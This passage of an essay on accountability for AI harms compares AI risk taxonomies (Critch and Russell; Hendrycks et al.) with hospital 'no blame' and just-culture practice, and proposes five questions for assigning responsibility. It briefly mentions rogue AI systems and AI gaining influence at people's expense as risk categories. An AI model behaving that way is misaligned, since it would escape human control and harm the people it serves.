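The tree helps with accountability because it separates a company that failed to foresee a harm from one that accepted the harm to make money. In the story about wilful indifference, some employees complain, and one gets an outside group to audit the company. The auditors can't understand the system, which no law requires the company to make understandable, and they find no fault. The story therefore includes both a company that prefers not to know and a missing rule that allows this. Critch and Russell address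 both by proposing AI systems that auditors can interpret and regular examinations of companies.

The trouble is that if no single group is primarily accountable, the tree stops at its first question, before the questions about what the creators expected or intended. In another of Critch and Russell's stories, scientists release a free program that predicts people's behaviour from public data. Employers use it to predict which applicants are likely to be arrested and turn those people away. Some of the rejected applicants steal to get by, the police use the same program to choose whom to investigate, and each arrest makes the next prediction worse. Critch and Russell classified this as diffusion of responsibility. But the employers chose to screen applicants this way, the police chose to rely on the predictions, and after a few years both could have known what effect they were having.

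They wrote that in such cases "no one is uniquely accountable", which leaves room for several accountable parties. A hurried reader can easily miss this, as with Shah and colleagues' phrase about harms where no single agent is at fault. Which heading applies also depends on whether we consider companies together or separately. Half a dozen companies racing to build AI are a diffuse group, but any one of them that expects its haste to endanger people and hurries anyway is wilfully indifferent.

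Critch and Russell had good reason to include a category without a main culprit, which they called a hedge. The other five types assume a creator with clear intentions, but some dangers come from many systems that different people built for different purposes. They concluded that somebody needs to monitor how algorithms interact worldwide, because no single company may be able to notice the danger. But the tree would serve accountability better if people asked the later questions of every contributor, including those who use the technology or could regulate it, whatever the answer to the first question.

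### Sorting risks by cause

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) of the non-profit Center for AI Safety, sorts dangers by their most immediate cause. Its four sources of risk are malicious use (an intentional cause), an AI race (environmental or structural), organisational failures (accidental) and rogue AIs (internal to the AI system).

The paper's examples show how hard it is to distinguish a race from an organisational failure. In December 1984, gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and injured up to half a million. The company had neglected maintenance and staff training as profits fell. Hendrycks and his co-authors used Bhopal as an example of competitive pressure, but it would fit equally well with Chernobyl and the Challenger disaster, their examples of organisational failure. They also recognised that the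 causes interact. For example, a race may lead a company to spend less on information security, so that a thief can steal its model and misuse it. A regulator can learn much more from that chain than from any one of the four labels, because it includes a security budget that somebody could have protected.

Hendrycks and colleagues went further than Zwetsloot and Dafoe in their claims about AI companies. They accepted that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic cared about safety, but wrote that these values "do not stand a chance against evolutionary pressures". Their evidence was that OpenAI created a profit-making structure in 2019 to raise money, and that Anthropic moved from safety research into selling products. Both companies gave in to pressure, but that doesn't prove that they had to. The delays of 2026 count against the claim that companies must give in, at least over a few months.

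They also used "selfish behavior" for AI systems that take over work and leave people unemployed, even if the systems have no concept of a human. They meant only that such systems gain influence at people's expense. Still, like "jobs lost to AI", the phrase leaves out the managers.

They wanted the law to make developers liable for the damage their systems cause, and regulation to hold all developers to a common standard, so they were not trying to protect the companies. They also warned that military leaders could escape punishment for war crimes by blaming automated weapons.

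In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) called for attention to both actors and structures. Krueger, who had worried that the word "accident" absolves developers, was a co-author. They studied software that pursues goals over long periods with few instructions and little supervision. Some critics thought that calling such software an agent would distract people from human responsibility. Chan and colleagues replied that people can still be responsible for what an agent does, just as an employer can be liable for negligently hiring somebody who then causes harm. They wrote that a developer is probably at least partly to blame when its system hurts people, and that economic incentives and company culture probably matter too.

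Most people on either side of the argument over structural risk could accept that position. But the paper gives it only a few sentences and does not explain how to tell pressure from choice in a particular case.

### What hospitals learned from "no blame"

Aviation and medicine have repeatedly had to work out how to keep both pressures and choices in view. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report safety problems, including their own mistakes, to a confidential NASA system. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration generally imposes no penalty. The protection has never covered deliberate violations, crimes or accidents.

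American medicine took up a similar idea around 2000, after the report *To Err Is Human* drew attention to how many patients die from medical mistakes. The British psychologist James Reason had compared safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes, and argued that an accident happens when the holes line up. If that is right, punishing the last person involved does not fix the weaknesses in the safeguards.

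In *Personal accountability in healthcare* (2012), Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, gave two reasons for the success of this "no blame" approach. He thought it was largely correct, because good people trying their best make most errors. It was also politically convenient, because American doctors associated any mention of errors with lawsuits, and he believed that nothing else would have persuaded them to take part. The approach led to real improvements, such as bar codes and computerised prescriptions. It shows that an explanation can suit the people it excuses and still be mostly true.

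Wachter used the death of a 36-year-old man, whom he called Scott Torrence, to show what a focus on faulty systems left out. Torrence hit his head while playing basketball, and his local hospital had no scanner. A neurologist at a larger hospital twice refused the transfer because the case sounded like harmless vertigo. Another doctor there eventually accepted Torrence, but staff missed a subtle sign on his scan. When Torrence got worse that night, the neurologist, reached at home, said he would see him in the morning. By then Torrence had died of a stroke. Wachter accepted that a better system might have saved him, but thought the neurologist's refusal to come in looked like a personal failing.

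Reason had never wanted to abolish blame. He called a no-blame culture "neither feasible nor desirable" and proposed a "just culture", in which staff can report problems safely but know which conduct is unacceptable. David Marx, an American engineer and lawyer, turned this into a scheme with three kinds of conduct:

- Human error is a slip or mistake, such as picking up the wrong bottle.
- At-risk behaviour is a shortcut that the person doesn't see as risky, like rolling through a stop sign at a quiet junction.
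- Reckless behaviour is consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk.

Marx thought that only recklessness deserved blame. Two other American safety experts, Allan Frankel and Michael Leonard, suggested that punishment may be justified if the person was knowingly impaired, consciously chose to do something unsafe or had a history of unsafe acts. It may also be justified if colleagues with similar training would probably not have made the same mistake, a check they called the substitution test.

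The substitution test and the structural reply both depend on whether a replacement would have behaved the same way. In a hospital, the fact that a replacement would have done the same can excuse a mistake, but not a conscious decision to do something unsafe, which is judged separately. An AI company that knowingly shortens its safety tests because all its rivals do would pass the substitution test but could still be punished.

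### Fix the system, then enforce the rule

Wachter and Pronovost (2009), in *Balancing "no blame" with accountability in patient safety*, applied the idea to hand washing. In The Health Care Blog's *Physician accountability for violation of safety rules* (2009), Wachter wrote that staff at most hospitals cleaned their hands only 30 to 70 per cent of the times they should have. Managers told him they were "trying to fix the system", although he saw gel dispensers every two feet. His own hospital would suspend him for leaving paperwork unsigned, but he could go five years without cleaning his hands and face no consequences. Chesley Sullenberger, the pilot who landed an airliner on the Hudson River, told him that an airline would fire a pilot who refused to complete a pre-flight checklist.

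Wachter and Pronovost recommended considering penalties for breaking a safety rule once six conditions were met. The problem must be important, with strong evidence that the rule reduces harm. The hospital must also have taught its staff about the rule, made it easy to follow, told them what they would be held accountable for, and set up fair checks. Wachter and Pronovost thought "no blame" was the wrong tool for rules that hospitals had already made easy to follow.

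In their scheme, improving the system removes the excuse. A law requiring every AI developer to run eight weeks of safety tests would do the same, because a company that stopped after four could no longer blame its rivals. But fixing the system before penalizing anyone is a problem when applied to AI. A hospital's managers control both the dispensers and the discipline, whereas AI companies can help decide whether anyone fixes the system. If penalties had to wait for the law to change, a company could avoid them by lobbying against the change.

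Hospitals also gave more protection to powerful people. Most American doctors were self-employed and could take their patients and revenue elsewhere. Wachter noted that some hospitals disciplined nurses, who were their employees, for reckless behaviour but left doctors alone. In 2022, a Tennessee jury convicted RaDonda Vaught, a nurse, of criminally negligent homicide for giving a patient the wrong drug, a fatal mistake she had admitted. A judge sentenced her to three years' probation. Paradiso (2022), in *Rebuilding trust in just culture*, wrote that nurses had feared being blamed for system failures even before the verdict, and that their leaders now had to rebuild trust.

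Wachter also told a story about Jeannette Ives-Erickson, a nursing leader at a large American hospital, who moved responsibility in the other direction. She used to ask nurses who had made a serious error whether they had done it on purpose. If they said no, she told them the fault was hers, because she was responsible for creating safe systems. She gave an entirely structural explanation and named herself as the person accountable.

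### Did just culture work?

Edwards (2018), in *An assessment of the impact of just culture on quality and safety in US hospitals*, compared survey answers from 270 hospitals with official quality ratings. Of these hospitals, 211 (78 per cent) had adopted just culture. Edwards found no link between adoption and the ratings, and no improvement in staff's views of how punitive their hospitals were.

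More than half of the hospitals believed that just culture had helped, according to HealthExec's *‘Just Culture’ has failed to eliminate ‘culture of blame’ in hospitals*. Staff were less positive. In the national survey that Edwards used, only 45 per cent said that their hospital responded to errors without punishing people, and managers' ratings were about 20 per cent higher than staff's, as Physician's Weekly (2018) reported. But Edwards did not measure what each hospital had done, and some treated just culture as little more than a set of principles for nurses, so his results are weaker evidence against practising just culture than against announcing it.

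Mersey Care, a British health trust, provides some encouraging evidence. It uses a "restorative" version that concentrates on repairing harm to everyone involved. According to *The last resort*, suspensions and dismissals fell there while staff reported more adverse events. This compares one organisation before and after a change, so other causes are possible. *Leadership and Organizational Responses After Patient Safety Incidents*, a systematic review, found "extremely limited" direct evidence about reporting and disclosure, and no study that had followed actual reporting rates over time. Even a favourable review, *Adverse event reporting and patient safety*, recommended standard measures of whether such programmes work.

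Some critics object to grading culpability at all. *Restorative Just Culture* describes the grading schemes as retributive, because they typically end in warnings and suspensions, and warns that the process can harm staff and their organisations. Dixon-Woods and Pronovost (2016), in *Patient safety and the problem of many hands*, had a different concern. They thought patient safety had been so hard to improve partly because many people and organisations contribute to each result, which makes it difficult to hold any one of them responsible. Pronovost, who had argued for penalties seven years earlier, now saw a problem that penalising individual doctors and nurses could not solve.

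### Five questions for any AI harm

The questions below combine these proposals with ideas from the philosophers and critics discussed earlier. None of those writers proposed this set of questions, and nobody has tested it.

1. What would anyone in this position have been pushed to do?
2. What did the actor know, and what other options were open?
3. Who helped to build or defend the pressure?
4. Who can change it?
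5. What does each of them now owe?

The first question comes from the structural perspective of 2019, and the second is the one that just culture adds to the substitution test. The third comes from critics such as Brennan and colleagues, who showed companies protecting the conditions they compete under. The last two follow Iris Marion Young, who argued that powerful participants have a larger duty, and McKeown, who thought they could also be to blame for not using their power. Anyone using the questions should answer all five, even if the first answer suggests that nobody had much choice.

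| | Uber's crash in Tempe | Anthropic's pause pledge | The slowdown of autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pressure** | Keep up with rivals and run more test cars | Keep pace with rivals that had not promised to pause | Wait for someone else to slow down first |
| **Options** | Keep a second operator, or make Volvo's brakes work with its own system | Keep the pledge and its exception, or make delay the default | Delay models for months and open records to evaluators |
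| **Who built or defended the pressure** | Uber's managers, and Arizona through its lax rules | Anthropic, as one more strong competitor, and opponents of stricter laws | Companies that fought state bills, and a White House that wanted to win |
| **Who can change it** | State and federal regulators | Congress, or the leading companies together | Congress, with China for a pause of several years |
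| **What they owe** | Uber: compensation, which it settled, and an account of who approved the cuts. Arizona: rules for every developer | Anthropic: support for a strong rule that also binds itself. Congress: that rule | Companies: full access for evaluators. Washington: a limit that somebody can enforce |

Some of these answers are better supported than others. The Tempe investigators documented Uber's options in detail, but part of the evidence about the pressure on its engineers is second-hand. The last row contains moral judgements, and someone could accept every fact above them and still reject them.

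The questions can also improve a single sentence. Hendrycks and his co-authors predicted in 2023 that even companies that wanted to take more care were "likely to be swept along by competitive pressures". That was a reasonable forecast about companies in general, but as a description of what Anthropic did in February 2026, it would leave out the decision and everyone who could have changed the conditions. A better description would be "Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because it expected less careful rivals to carry on, and Congress had passed no law to stop them." This names the pressure, the company that gave in to it and the legislature that could have relieved it.

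### The cost of answering all five

A full explanation takes time. The NTSB needed 20 months to explain the Tempe crash, even with access to the car's data and Uber's staff. A reporter writing that evening would have known little more than that a test car had killed a woman. A company can exploit the delay by asking everyone to wait for the whole story. Reporters can usually start with who made the decision and add the pressure behind it when there is evidence for it.

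Every answer can also be disputed. Anthropic could fairly say that it replaced its pledge with narrower commitments, and its rivals would object to the description "less careful". The third question has no natural end because whoever built the pressure was usually under pressure too, as in the century of argument about 1914. A company with good lawyers can use such disputes to make a simple case look complicated.

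Hospitals have found that people disagree even when the facts are clear. According to *Reconciling Safety and Safeguarding in Health and Social Care*, professional groups may differ over which behaviour is acceptable, and hindsight leads people to judge the same conduct differently depending on how badly things turned out. In the invented case of the drug-dosing software, most people would condemn the firm and overlook its luckier rival. Judging each company by what it knew at launch would correct for this, but that requires records from companies that have hurt nobody yet, and they have little reason to hand them over.
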